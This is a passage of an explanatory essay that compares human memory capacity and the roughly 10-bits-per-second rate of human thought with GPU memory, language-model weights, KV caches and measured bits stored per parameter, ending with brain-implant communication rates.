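The part from experience is about 20 times the 1.5 billion bits calculated from Landauer's rates. It is deliberately exaggerated by assuming a rate five times as high, no sleep, 100 years instead of 70, and no forgetting.

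The rate of 10 bits per second is a round number, not a strict maximum. Zheng and Meister describe it as the rate of a champion at memorising shuffled packs of cards, but their table lists that champion at 17.7 bits per second, which would supply 7 GB in a century. The highest rate in the table, 50 bits per second for recognising objects over half a second, would supply 20 GB, which is 3,000 times less than the synapses could record.

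A stronger objection to the limit is that the eyes take in far more than 10 bits per second, and some of that information might change the brain without reaching conscious perception. Zheng and Meister cite experiments in response, in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines at orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. But narrowing the range from 180 degrees to 40 conveys only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, even if it changes a great many synapses.

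That argument works for broad statistics, which are the same all over the visual field, but not for memories of particular things, some of which people form without noticing. In *High-Fidelity Visual Long-Term Memory within an Unattended Blink of an Eye*, people stored details of objects while attending to words printed over the objects. In *Implicit effect of visual long-term memory for nonverbal objects on recognition judgment*, unfamiliar shapes still affected people's judgements after about three weeks, though they could hardly recall the shapes consciously. One man relearned word lists 67 years after first memorising them. He didn't recognise the words, but he learned them considerably better in the original order than in a scrambled one.

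People remember more than they can report, so an open question such as "What do you remember?" would not reveal all of it. Landauer's multiple-choice tests detect at least part of the rest, because people can choose correctly from a vague feeling of familiarity. Unnoticed learning also seems to have limits. It may fail for objects away from the centre of gaze, and people remember pictures poorly when each appears for less than half a second.

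### Bicycles, faces and restaurants

Merkle notes that Landauer did not measure the information retained in learning to ride a bicycle. If physical practice obeys the limit of 10 bits per second, 10,000 hours of it supply at most 360 million bits, or 45 MB. For a single skill, that is about a third of Landauer's total for all memory, but less than 1 per cent of the lifetime limit. The 10-bit limit may not apply to physical practice, however, because muscles and joints constantly send signals to the brain, and none of these experiments shows how much of that information a learner keeps.

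Picking one person out of eight billion by their face takes only 33 bits. Even at a generous 10,000 bits per face, 5,000 familiar faces would need just 6 MB. The ability to recognise the same face from the side, in bad light or ten years older is much harder to measure. Everyone in a memory experiment already has that ability, including the comparison group, so subtracting one group's score from the other's removes it. Landauer's lifetime total includes it only if babies and children learn at the same 2 bits per second as adults, and tests on adults cannot show whether they do.

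General knowledge has the opposite effect, making memory look larger than it is. Someone describing a restaurant meal from last month can fill in the menu, the waiter and the bill from knowing how restaurants work, and needs to remember only what was unusual. A well-designed test removes such inferences by using a comparison group that can make them too, but everyday experience has no such group. People often fail to notice that someone has flipped a familiar picture from left to right, although recording which way it faced would take a single bit. In one well-known experiment, a man asked a pedestrian for directions, and while two people carried a door between them, a different man took his place and continued the conversation. Many pedestrians did not notice the change.

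### Why so many synapses for so few bits

Landauer's billion bits, spread over 10¹⁴ synapses, come to one bit for every 100,000 synapses. If his figure is ten times too low, as Smith believes, the ratio is still one bit for every 10,000. Each synapse could apparently hold several bits, so the gap between what the brain could store and what people demonstrably remember is even wider. Either people remember far more than they ever show, or the brain uses most of its synaptic capacity for something other than storing separate memories.

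*Graceful forgetting* (2025) considers the first possibility, that the brain keeps everything the senses deliver. It concludes that this would take a lot of resources but is hard to rule out for lack of capacity, because much might be stored outside synaptic strengths. Smith estimates a lifetime of visual input at 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 500 TB, about eight times what 10¹⁴ synapses could record. Compression might close that gap, but a person would also need some way to search the stored material, and most of it would never be useful.

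Redundancy is the usual explanation for the second possibility. Losing a few neurons does not erase a memory, so the brain presumably stores each memory in many places. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* divides its synaptic estimate by ten to allow for this, which explains only one of the four or five orders of magnitude. Zheng and Meister also mention massive redundancy, but they later report little sign of duplicate neurons. Many types of neuron in the fruit fly exist in just two copies, one on each side of the brain, and a small stroke in the human visual cortex can blind part of the visual field. This evidence weakens the explanation but does not rule it out, because a memory could still be spread across thousands of synapses on neurons that are all different.

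Learning rules may also waste capacity. An engineer filling a memory chip can place every bit wherever it fits best, but a synapse can respond only to signals that reach it, and it has to change while older memories still depend on it. Zheng and Meister argue that the brain can use very inefficient learning rules because it has 50 TB available to store 5 GB of information. That makes waste possible, but it does not explain why the brain evolved so many synapses, which take energy to build and maintain.

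Landauer speculated that the brain has far more hardware than its stored information strictly needs because the extra hardware lets people find facts quickly and combine them in new ways. He did not calculate how much hardware this would take. Standing's students usually needed only a second or two to pick out a picture they had seen among 10,000 others. Neurons in the cortex typically fire a few times a second, so there was no time to check the pictures one by one, and many synapses must have worked in parallel. If Landauer is right, many synapses act as both processor and memory, and comparing their whole capacity with a GPU's HBM counts hardware used for computing as storage.

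## What fits in a GPU's memory

While a language model runs, the GPU's HBM holds the model's weights, the KV cache of every conversation in progress and some working space. The weights usually take the most room. Their size is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, which reduces the same model to 100 GB at 8 bits or 50 GB at 4 bits.

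Real models are somewhat larger than their parameter counts imply. Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December (Amazon, 2026), is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, so it should take 2.2 TB at 16 bits per parameter, 1.1 TB at 8 bits or 550 GB at 4 bits. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists the downloads at 2.22 TB, 1.17 TB and 626 GB. The 4-bit version is 14 per cent larger than predicted. Part of the excess probably comes from the scale factor that 4-bit formats store for each small block of weights, which raises the total to about 4.25 bits per parameter. Developers also tend to keep a few sensitive parts of a model at higher precision.

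### The KV cache

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and in most layers each new token draws on the tokens before it. Reprocessing the earlier tokens every time would be wasteful, so the model stores two short lists of numbers for each of them, a key and a value. The key determines how much influence the earlier token gets, and the value is what it contributes. Each layer usually stores several such pairs per token, one for each "key-value head". The size of the cache in bytes is therefore

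2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens × conversations

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 64 numbers, at 2 bytes per number. Its layers alternate between using the whole text and using a short window of recent tokens, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, so the cache keeps growing with the text in only 18 of them:

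2 × 18 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 36,864 bytes per token

The model's context window, the longest text it can work with at once, is 131,072 tokens. A full window takes 4.8 GB, plus about 5 MB for the other 18 layers. Fifty conversations of that length would need 240 GB, nearly four times the size of the weights. Memory therefore limits how many long conversations a GPU can batch.

The working space holds intermediate results and the software's own data. The hobbyist site localmodel-run budgets 62.4 GB for gpt-oss-120b with a 4,000-token context, 3.4 GB more than it gives for the weights. The cache for a text that short is only about 0.15 GB by the formula, so nearly all of the 3.4 GB is working space. This estimate is rough because the working space depends on the software and the batch size.

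### Which models fit on one GPU

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page lists 117 billion parameters and says the model fits on a single 80 GB GPU. SemiAnalysis reports that more than 90 per cent of the parameters take 4.25 bits each. At that rate the whole model would occupy 62 GB, leaving room on an H100 for about three maximum-length conversations.

A 288 GB GPU can hold a model more than three times as large. Doubleword's *Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B* mentions one candidate, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. It has 397 billion parameters, according to its name, and they take up about 210 GB at 4.25 bits each.

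The rule of half a byte per parameter can underestimate how much memory a model needs. By that rule, the 550 billion parameters of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra would take 275 GB and just fit on a Rubin. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, citing NVIDIA's documentation, reports that the weights of the 4-bit version take about 330 GiB, or 354 GB (a GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7 per cent more than a GB). That is too big for a Rubin but would fit on AMD's 432 GB MI455X. For the 16-bit version, NVIDIA specifies at least sixteen H100s or eight B300s.

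| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Weights at about 4 bits | 80 GB GPU | 288 GB GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 62 GB (calculated) | Fits | Fits |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 210 GB (calculated) | Too big | Fits |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 354 GB | Too big | Too big |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 626 GB | Too big | Too big |
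| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,560 GB | Too big | Too big |

Kimi K3's parameter counts come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, and its download size from Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The model's weights alone would fill five 288 GB GPUs and part of a sixth. Ergo's 4-bit weights would fit on three, but Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* gives a minimum of four, presumably to leave room for the KV cache and to divide the model evenly. Mistral Large 4, whose weights became public in October, has a trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*) and would need at least 500 GB of memory at 4 bits.

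Companies do not publish the sizes of their closed models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated them from how many obscure facts each model could recall, and concluded that several were plausibly larger than the biggest open-weight model of the time, which had 1.6 trillion parameters. The estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction, but even a model a third that size would take about 270 GB at 4 bits per parameter, leaving little room for anything else in the GPU's memory.

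All five models in the table are mixture-of-experts models. Most of each layer consists of separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the design with an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, which uses two of its eight experts per layer. It has 47 billion parameters in total and uses 13 billion per token. The six unused experts account for the difference of 34 billion, so each has about 5.7 billion parameters across all layers, and every token uses the remaining 1.7 billion. (The guide's own breakdown, with 5 billion shared parameters, would give 15.5 billion per token instead of 13.)

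All 47 billion parameters have to stay in memory because the router selects experts separately for every token in every layer, and the next token may need any of them. A batch of many conversations uses most of the experts anyway. The design reduces arithmetic and, for a single conversation, the amount of data the GPU has to read, but it does not reduce the memory required. Ergo uses 5 per cent of its parameters per token and Kimi K3 less than 4 per cent, but both models need enough memory for all their parameters.

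### How much of it is knowledge

The bytes that a model occupies set an upper limit on what it has learned. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model learns by training it on facts with a known entropy. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun. The number of possible combinations sets the information per person:

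log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) = 47.6 bits

They turned the facts into English sentences and trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on them from scratch. Then they measured how uncertain each model's predictions of the names and facts still were, ignoring filler words. They calculated capacity by dividing the reduction in uncertainty from training by the number of parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, the best models reached 2 bits per parameter and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, the figure was 1 bit. The models could also use the stored facts to answer questions about half of the people after some training on questions about the other half.

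*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested memory with random strings instead of language. The researchers trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries 11 bits and each string 704, and no general pattern helps to predict them. A model that has memorised a string predicts it well, so a compression program can use the model's predictions to encode the string in fewer bits. The number of bits saved measures how much the model remembers. As the researchers added strings, the total saving rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

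The two results differ partly because the tests count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn how the sentences worked, which takes capacity that their test doesn't count. Both figures come from models far smaller than those in the table and from training data made for the purpose, so they are closer to an upper limit than to what a commercial model retains. When Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with facts about people who appeared too rarely to be learned, the models' capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times each fell 20-fold. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss to twofold.

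Going from 16 to 32 bits of precision per parameter adds little capacity. It raised the average that Morris and colleagues measured only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li converted trained 16-bit models to 8 bits with no noticeable loss, but at 4 bits the capacity dropped to 0.7 bits per parameter. In *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), heavily quantised small models still used rare words they could no longer define. Models that OpenAI and others release in 4-bit form may store more than 0.7 bits per parameter, because training can adapt the weights to the coarser format, as Allen-Zhu and Li recommend.

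The idle experts in a mixture-of-experts model also store knowledge. With 32 experts per layer, Allen-Zhu and Li's models used 8.8 per cent of their parameters per token, yet ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge per parameter. Li also found that, for models released by companies, the total number of parameters was a better guide than the number used per token to how many factual questions a model could answer. Newer models could answer no more of these questions than older ones of the same size, although they had improved at reasoning.

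Later measurements vary with the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter with random labels, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 bits per parameter for the small sets of extra weights that developers add to a finished model. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that all such work understates capacity because the models had too little training. For sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts, they looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could memorise each set perfectly. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

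Width is only part of a model's size. Each model also contained a table with a row of numbers for every entity and relation. This table grew with the number of facts, so the total number of parameters still rose at least in proportion to the facts. No training method can avoid this limit for long, since a 16-bit parameter cannot store more than 16 bits.

### The ratios

At 2 bits of learned information per 8-bit parameter, an H100 full of weights could hold 20 GB of knowledge, a quarter of its memory, and a Rubin could hold 72 GB. Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per 16-bit parameter gives slightly less, 18 GB and 65 GB. The table compares both kinds of figure with three human estimates: how much 10¹⁴ synapses could record, the most that genes and a century of experience could supply, and how much Landauer found people remember.

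| GPU figure | Synapses (62.5 TB) | Lifetime supply (5 GB) | Landauer (0.125 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 GB of HBM | 780 times less | 16 times more | 640 times more |
| 288 GB of HBM | 217 times less | 58 times more | 2,300 times more |
| 20 GB learned (80 GB GPU) | 3,100 times less | 4 times more | 160 times more |
| 72 GB learned (288 GB GPU) | 870 times less | 14 times more | 580 times more |

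Storing the strengths of a brain's synapses would take 62.5 TB. One GPU does not have that much HBM, but three Rubin racks have 62.2 TB between them, and a single rack has about 75 TB if its CPU memory counts. A working copy of the brain would also have to record which of 86 billion neurons each synapse leads to. That takes up to 36 bits per synapse, on top of the 5 for its strength, and brings the total to about 516 TB, or the HBM of 1,800 Rubin GPUs. Estimates of the storage needed for synapse strengths alone range from 10 to 590 TB, which is 35 to 2,000 times the memory of a Rubin GPU. The popular but unfounded figure of 2.5 petabytes is 31,000 times the memory of an H100.

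For knowledge, Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers is the figure to compare with the bits a model can learn. By that measure, an H100 could hold 160 times as much as a person and a Rubin 580 times as much. Accepting Smith's objection to Landauer's method would lower both ratios tenfold, and a model trained on messy data stores less than the maximum, but the GPU would probably still be ahead. However, Landauer tested what people had actually retained, while 2 bits per parameter is the most a model could retain. A general-knowledge test scored in bits for both would be a fairer comparison. Li's questions are close to this, but their scores are percentages of correct answers, and the questions cover only facts that someone has written down.

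The 5 GB column shows that a GPU has room several times over for everything a person could have learned, if the assumption of 10 bits per second is right. Dividing 288 GB of HBM by Landauer's 0.125 GB is less useful, because it compares the GPU's capacity with the amount a person remembers.

A model parameter holds about 2 bits of knowledge, 200,000 times what Landauer's estimate implies for the average synapse. Part of that gap exists because Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models only to store facts.

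### Long-term memory, working memory and notes

HBM holds both the weights, which correspond to long-term memory, and the KV cache, which corresponds to working memory. The weights contain what the model learned in training, and the cache contains the conversation so far. In ordinary use, a conversation doesn't change the weights, so the model resembles a patient who can no longer form lasting memories but has a complete transcript of the present conversation. HBM loses its contents when the power goes off, and the operator then has to reload the weights from disk.

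Human short-term memory is limited by the number of items it can hold, not by a fixed number of bits, which complicates comparing it with a model's context window. Most people can repeat about seven random digits, which carry 23 bits, or about five unrelated words, which carry 76 bits if drawn from a vocabulary of 40,000. Each item can stand for something already in long-term memory. Kimi K3's context window holds 1,048,576 tokens, or around 700,000 words of English, so it is far larger than human short-term memory if the two are treated as counterparts.

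People don't hold a whole book in short-term memory as they read it. At three words a second, someone would need 65 hours to read 700,000 words and, by Landauer's estimate of 0.4 bits per word, would retain 280,000 bits, or 35 kilobytes. The model has the exact wording available throughout the conversation, like a reader with the book open, but it may still fail to use the right passage. When the conversation ends, the model retains none of the text unless someone saves it, while the reader still remembers the 35 kilobytes.

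Bytes are an especially poor measure of the information in a model's cache. In gpt-oss-120b, each token of about four characters takes 36,864 bytes of cache, some 9,000 times the size of the text. A full context of half a megabyte of text occupies 4.8 GB, nearly 40 times Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers from a lifetime. The cache contains no information beyond the text and the weights, because the model can recompute it from them. Some newer designs avoid most of the cache's growth as the text gets longer. In 69 of its 93 attention layers, Kimi K3 keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of an entry for every token, which is more like what a human reader does.

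Documents kept in cheaper storage outside the GPU are like a person's books and notes. A model can search them and copy passages into its context, much as a person looks something up. A fair comparison has to include such storage for both sides or for neither. Model weights on a disk are different, because once an operator loads them, the GPU has everything that model learned, while a person who owns a Portuguese textbook still has to learn the language.

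AI can have perfect recall of files and of text in its context, but not of what it learned in training. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, roughly 60 TB at four characters per token. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could memorise 3.6 GB, less than a ten-thousandth of the training text. In their experiments with large sets of text, models completed passages they had trained on no more often than passages they had never seen. The models were reconstructing likely text from general patterns, much as people do when they describe a meal from last month, and such reconstructions can be fluent but wrong.

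Ten thousand GPUs running the same model hold ten thousand identical copies of its information, so adding up the memory in a data centre greatly overstates how much distinct information it holds. Ten thousand people share a language and much general knowledge, but each also has memories that the others don't.

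## How fast people take in and express information

A person perceives, decides and acts at about 10 bits per second, according to Zheng and Meister, who gathered measurements from most of the past century. Their limit of just under 4 GB for a century of experience is based on this rate. The eyes alone could supply information a hundred million times as fast. Both rates depend heavily on what counts as information, and neuroscientists disagree about whether the 10-bit figure covers everything a nervous system does.

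### Counting a typist's bits

An advanced typist copying a manuscript manages 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At 5 characters a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, each keystroke could carry log₂ 27, or 4.75, bits, so it is tempting to credit the typist with 47.5 bits per second. But English is so predictable that its entropy is only about 1 bit per character, which gives

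2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Meister explained the same result differently in an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. In the next second, the typist could produce any of roughly 1,000 plausible strings of letters, which amounts to about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10). Typists rely on the predictability of ordinary text, since they slow down drastically when copying random characters.

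The general formula is

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

where A stands for the person's possible actions and C for the context, meaning the task and everything that has happened so far. H(A) is the total uncertainty about what the person will do next. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the context, and it counts as noise. For a typist who makes no mistakes it is zero, because the manuscript determines every keystroke.

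The task determines which differences in a person's actions count as information. In typing, holding a key down for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not change the text, so it adds no information. Without a task, the number of bits depends on how finely the observer measures. Recording the position of a hand scratching a toe in micrometres gives more bits than recording it in centimetres. Zheng and Meister therefore give no rate for dancing or dreaming.

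The figure of 1 bit per character also depends on who or what predicts the text. *Information Theory and Language* describes an experiment in which 683 people made more than 100,000 guesses at the next character of an English text. Their guesses implied an entropy of 1.4 bits per character, or 1.22 in the trials where people guessed best. Language models' predictions imply just above 1. The same typing therefore conveys 14 bits per second if an average person does the predicting and about 10 if a language model does.

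### Other tasks

This table gives most of Zheng and Meister's other figures, with the basis for each.

| Activity | Bits per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes |
| Choice reactions | about 5 | Pressing the key that matches one of 2 to 10 lamps |
| Tetris | about 7 | Choosing where to place each piece |
| StarCraft | 10 | 1 bit per action by a professional player |
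| Moving the arm between targets | 10–12 | Best performance in runs of about 20 seconds |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds |
| Listening to English narration | about 13 | 160 words a minute, 1 bit per character |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 7 to 9 letters per glance of 200 to 250 milliseconds |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 | Usually two drawings out of 16 in half a second |

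Two other results suggest that slow fingers are not the main limit on the typing figure. In blindfold Rubik's cube events, competitors first study the cube and then solve it without looking. A cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one conveys 65 bits. Competitors spend about as long looking as turning, whereas they would spend far less time looking if slow hands were the main limit. In the choice-reaction experiments, people took about a fifth of a second longer to respond each time the number of lamps doubled. They pressed only one key however many lamps there were, so the extra time must have gone into choosing.

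Some of the entries are less reliable than they look. In Tetris, a T-shaped piece has up to 36 possible placements, or 5.2 bits. The best players place three or four pieces a second, which gives 16 to 21 bits per second rather than the 7 listed. The professional StarCraft player reaches 1,000 actions a minute, which at 1 bit each is 16.7 bits per second. Zheng and Meister give that figure in their appendix but 10 in their table. Their reading rate is probably too high. It implies 340 to 540 words a minute, but *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an average of 238 for non-fiction, or about 20 bits per second.

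The figure for recognising objects assumes that each drawing shows one of 1,000 common things, so naming it conveys 10 bits. Recognising two drawings in half a second therefore gives 40 bits per second. But the half second covers only the time the drawings were visible. Viewers could keep working out what they had seen after the drawings disappeared, so their true rate must have been lower.

With these corrections, nearly all the rates fall between 5 and 20 bits per second, so 10 is a fair round number. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* gives a lower figure, 3 to 4 bits per second, for the narrower measure of cognitive control, the process that keeps thought and action directed at a goal.

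The rates are similar across tasks partly because of how researchers choose the tasks. Nearly every entry comes from a task with one goal and a known set of right answers, because those are the tasks Shannon's formula can handle. The economist Colin Camerer, quoted by Neith in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, suspects that such experiments don't show everything the brain can do, and would like to see measurements of much more complicated expert skills.

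### Why speech comes out at 13 or 39 bits per second

*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) analysed recordings of speech in 17 languages and found that all of them convey about 39 bits per second. This rate is the syllables spoken per second multiplied by the bits of information in each syllable. Xie and Alanwar note that languages spoken faster carry fewer bits per syllable. To reach 39 bits per second, a language spoken at 8 syllables a second needs 4.9 bits per syllable, and one spoken at 5 syllables a second needs 7.8.

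That is three times the 13 bits per second that Zheng and Meister calculate for English narration, mainly because the two calculations assume listeners who differ in how well they can predict what comes next. Coupé and colleagues estimated how predictable each syllable is from the one before it. The lower rate uses a figure of 1 bit per character, which assumes a listener who uses all the preceding text. After "she put the kettle on and made a cup of", most listeners expect "tea" or "coffee", but a listener who had caught only "of" could expect almost anything, and so would get more information from the next word. Coupé and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves some redundancy uncounted and that the true rate is lower.

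At 160 words a minute, 13 bits per second is about 5 bits a word, equivalent to choosing among 32 equally likely words. A rate of 39 bits per second would require almost 15 bits a word, equivalent to choosing among about 25,000. Speaking speed may also explain some of the gap, because 160 words a minute is a recommended pace for instruction and people often talk faster. For someone following a talk in their own language, 13 bits per second is the better estimate.

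The rate of 39 bits per second also does not apply to everyone. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* found that people speaking a second language produce fewer syllables per second and convey less information with each one. Together, these differences make their information rate very low, whereas between languages, differences in speed and information per syllable offset each other.

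Neither figure counts the speaker's identity, emotion or tone of voice. One channel of CD-quality sound takes 705,600 bits per second, and phone networks can compress speech to as little as 4,750 bits per second while keeping it intelligible. That is still over 100 times the 39 bits per second that Coupé and colleagues attribute to the words. Some of the extra bits describe the voice, and some are redundancy that the compression did not remove.

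These rates also don't measure how much a listener understands. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal when both people share a language, a history and a situation. "Same place as last year" is 23 characters, or about 23 bits, but it can tell an old friend which town, hotel and road the speaker means, because the friend already knows them and only needs to be told which ones apply.

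### What the senses supply

Zheng and Meister base their figure for the senses on cones, the cells in the eye that respond to light in daytime vision. A cone's voltage varies over a range of about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, so it has roughly 100 distinguishable levels, and it can change about 20 times a second. The Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information, then yields

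20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits/s

The 6 million cones in one eye could together carry 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to 10⁹ bits per second and use it as their figure for the senses as a whole.

The eye sends far less than that to the brain. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Strong stimulation can make them fire 50 times a second on average, and each spike carries about 2 bits, so the nerve can carry at most 100 million bits per second. It probably carries less in normal use. Xie and Alanwar describe recordings from guinea pigs that imply 875,000 bits per second for the animal's whole retina, or about 10 million when scaled up to a human retina. *Vision* (2025) gives a similar figure of about a megabyte (8 million bits) per second.

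The other senses add little to these totals. Estimates from the 1980s put touch at a million bits per second, hearing and smell at 100,000 each, and taste at 1,000. These figures are rough. Work from the 1950s put hearing at only 8,000 bits per second, and nobody has produced a modern total for touch.

Zheng and Meister divide 10⁹ bits per second of sensory input by 10 bits per second of behaviour to get 10⁸, which they call the "sifting number". They suggest it may be the largest unexplained number in brain science. However, the 10⁹ is a capacity, the most that the cones could carry if each received a different, rapidly changing signal. In an ordinary scene, neighbouring cones receive much the same light, and much of it stays the same from one moment to the next. The 10 bits per second is an information rate, which already excludes predictable content. Using the guinea-pig-based estimate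 of 10 million bits per second for what the optic nerve carries gives a ratio of a million, which is still enormous but a hundredth of the sifting number.

The same choice of rate affects a well-known argument about how much children learn by seeing. Xie and Alanwar report a calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times the text in the largest training sets for AI. For a child awake 12 hours a day, this requires about 130 million bits per second through both eyes combined. At 10 million bits per second per eye, the child would have taken in about a sixth as much, or eight times the text in those training sets.

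Most of what the senses supply is irrelevant to the task. A typist's eyes register the grain of the desk, but the grain doesn't affect which key the typist presses next. People also see less detail than they think. Only the centre of the visual field is sharp, and the eyes jump to a new point about three times a second, though people typically report making no more than 10 or 20 jumps a minute. The whole scene seems detailed because people find detail wherever they look.

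A low output rate does not mean that the brain is doing little work, because discarding information can take a lot of computing. Zheng and Meister give the example of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that used 650,000 artificial neurons to reduce a picture of 1.2 million bits to one of 1,000 labels, or 10 bits.

It remains unclear why the brain does only one such task at a time. Zheng and Meister estimate that a few square millimetres of cortex contain as many neurons as AlexNet, so the cortex would have room for many copies of it. Yet people at a party can follow only one conversation, and chess grandmasters consider lines of play one at a time. A single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second at 2 bits per spike, can carry about as much information per second as the whole person expresses. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if the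 brain ran 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister consider an evolutionary explanation. The first nervous systems steered animals towards food, and an animal in one place can make only one move at a time, so thinking may have inherited the same restriction. They consider this incomplete because it does not explain what billions of neurons in the front of the brain do. They tentatively suggest that those neurons manage rapid switching between small tasks, such as checking the mirror, the road and the speedometer while driving.

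### Movement and unconscious processing

The main published objection to the figure of 10 bits per second is that it leaves out most of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, two neuroscientists who study movement, raised this objection in a 2025 Comment that Xie and Alanwar summarise. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought, but argue that the unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's information throughput. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

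Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, puts a number on posture. Matt Angle heads Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, and so has a commercial interest in high data rates. The calculation takes 14 major joints, gives each of them 10 possible positions and records them 10 times a second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s

This estimate ignores how predictable movement is, just as counting the keys on a keyboard ignores how predictable a typist's text is. A knee is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second earlier, and in walking its position is largely predictable from the other leg. Recording posture without compression takes 465 bits per second, so the information rate must be lower.

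The objection is stronger than this calculation. Someone standing on a moving bus has to correct for unpredictable jolts, and will fall if they correct wrongly. Those corrections affect the outcome, so they should count as information by Zheng and Meister's own test. Their experiments on arm movements do not answer the objection, because people were deliberately aiming at targets.

According to Neith, Meister replied that the study covered mostly conscious activity, and that faster unconscious processing is possible "in principle" but nobody has demonstrated it. Meister wants proof that someone learned or responded much faster than expected without being aware of it. That is reasonable, but the lack of such proof is weak evidence against faster unconscious processing if few people have looked for it.

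Zheng and Meister did calculate one such rate for a fly, using published data on a tethered fly that tried to turn as its surroundings rotated. Its steering carried 0.62 bits per second, about a hundredth of what a single neuron in its visual system carries about the same kind of motion. That figure covers only one direction of steering. According to Angle, the human body can move in more than 200 independent ways. If people controlled 200 of these separately, each at the fly's rate, the total would be 124 bits per second. The true figure could be lower because people don't control them all separately, or higher because they may control each one more precisely than a fly steers. An experiment that disturbed people's balance at random and measured how closely their muscles followed the disturbances would be far more informative.

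Until someone does that, 10 bits per second is a well-supported estimate for language, reading and deliberate choices, but a poor one for everything the body does. Xie and Alanwar limit their use of it in the same way.

### Brain implants as a test

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into text, cursor movements or other commands. Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes one, has said that people have a "bandwidth problem" because communicating through fingers is too slow. Bypassing the hands and mouth should raise the rate if they are holding back a much faster mind, but not if the limit lies in thinking. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

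So far, people with brain implants have been no faster than healthy people using their hands or speaking. In 2021, an implant that decoded imagined handwriting produced 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. In 2023, another decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second by the calculation used for the typist. The blog Live in the Future gives 8 to 10 bits per second for Neuralink's implant. Paradromics' *Think Fast* implies a similar figure, as it describes just over 200 bits per second as more than 20 times Neuralink's first reported result.

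*Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that people pointing and clicking reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second with an ordinary mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 with Brainfingers, a BCI that needs no surgery. Scores from different tests are not strictly comparable, but Neuralink's users seem to be in the same range as people using a mouse.

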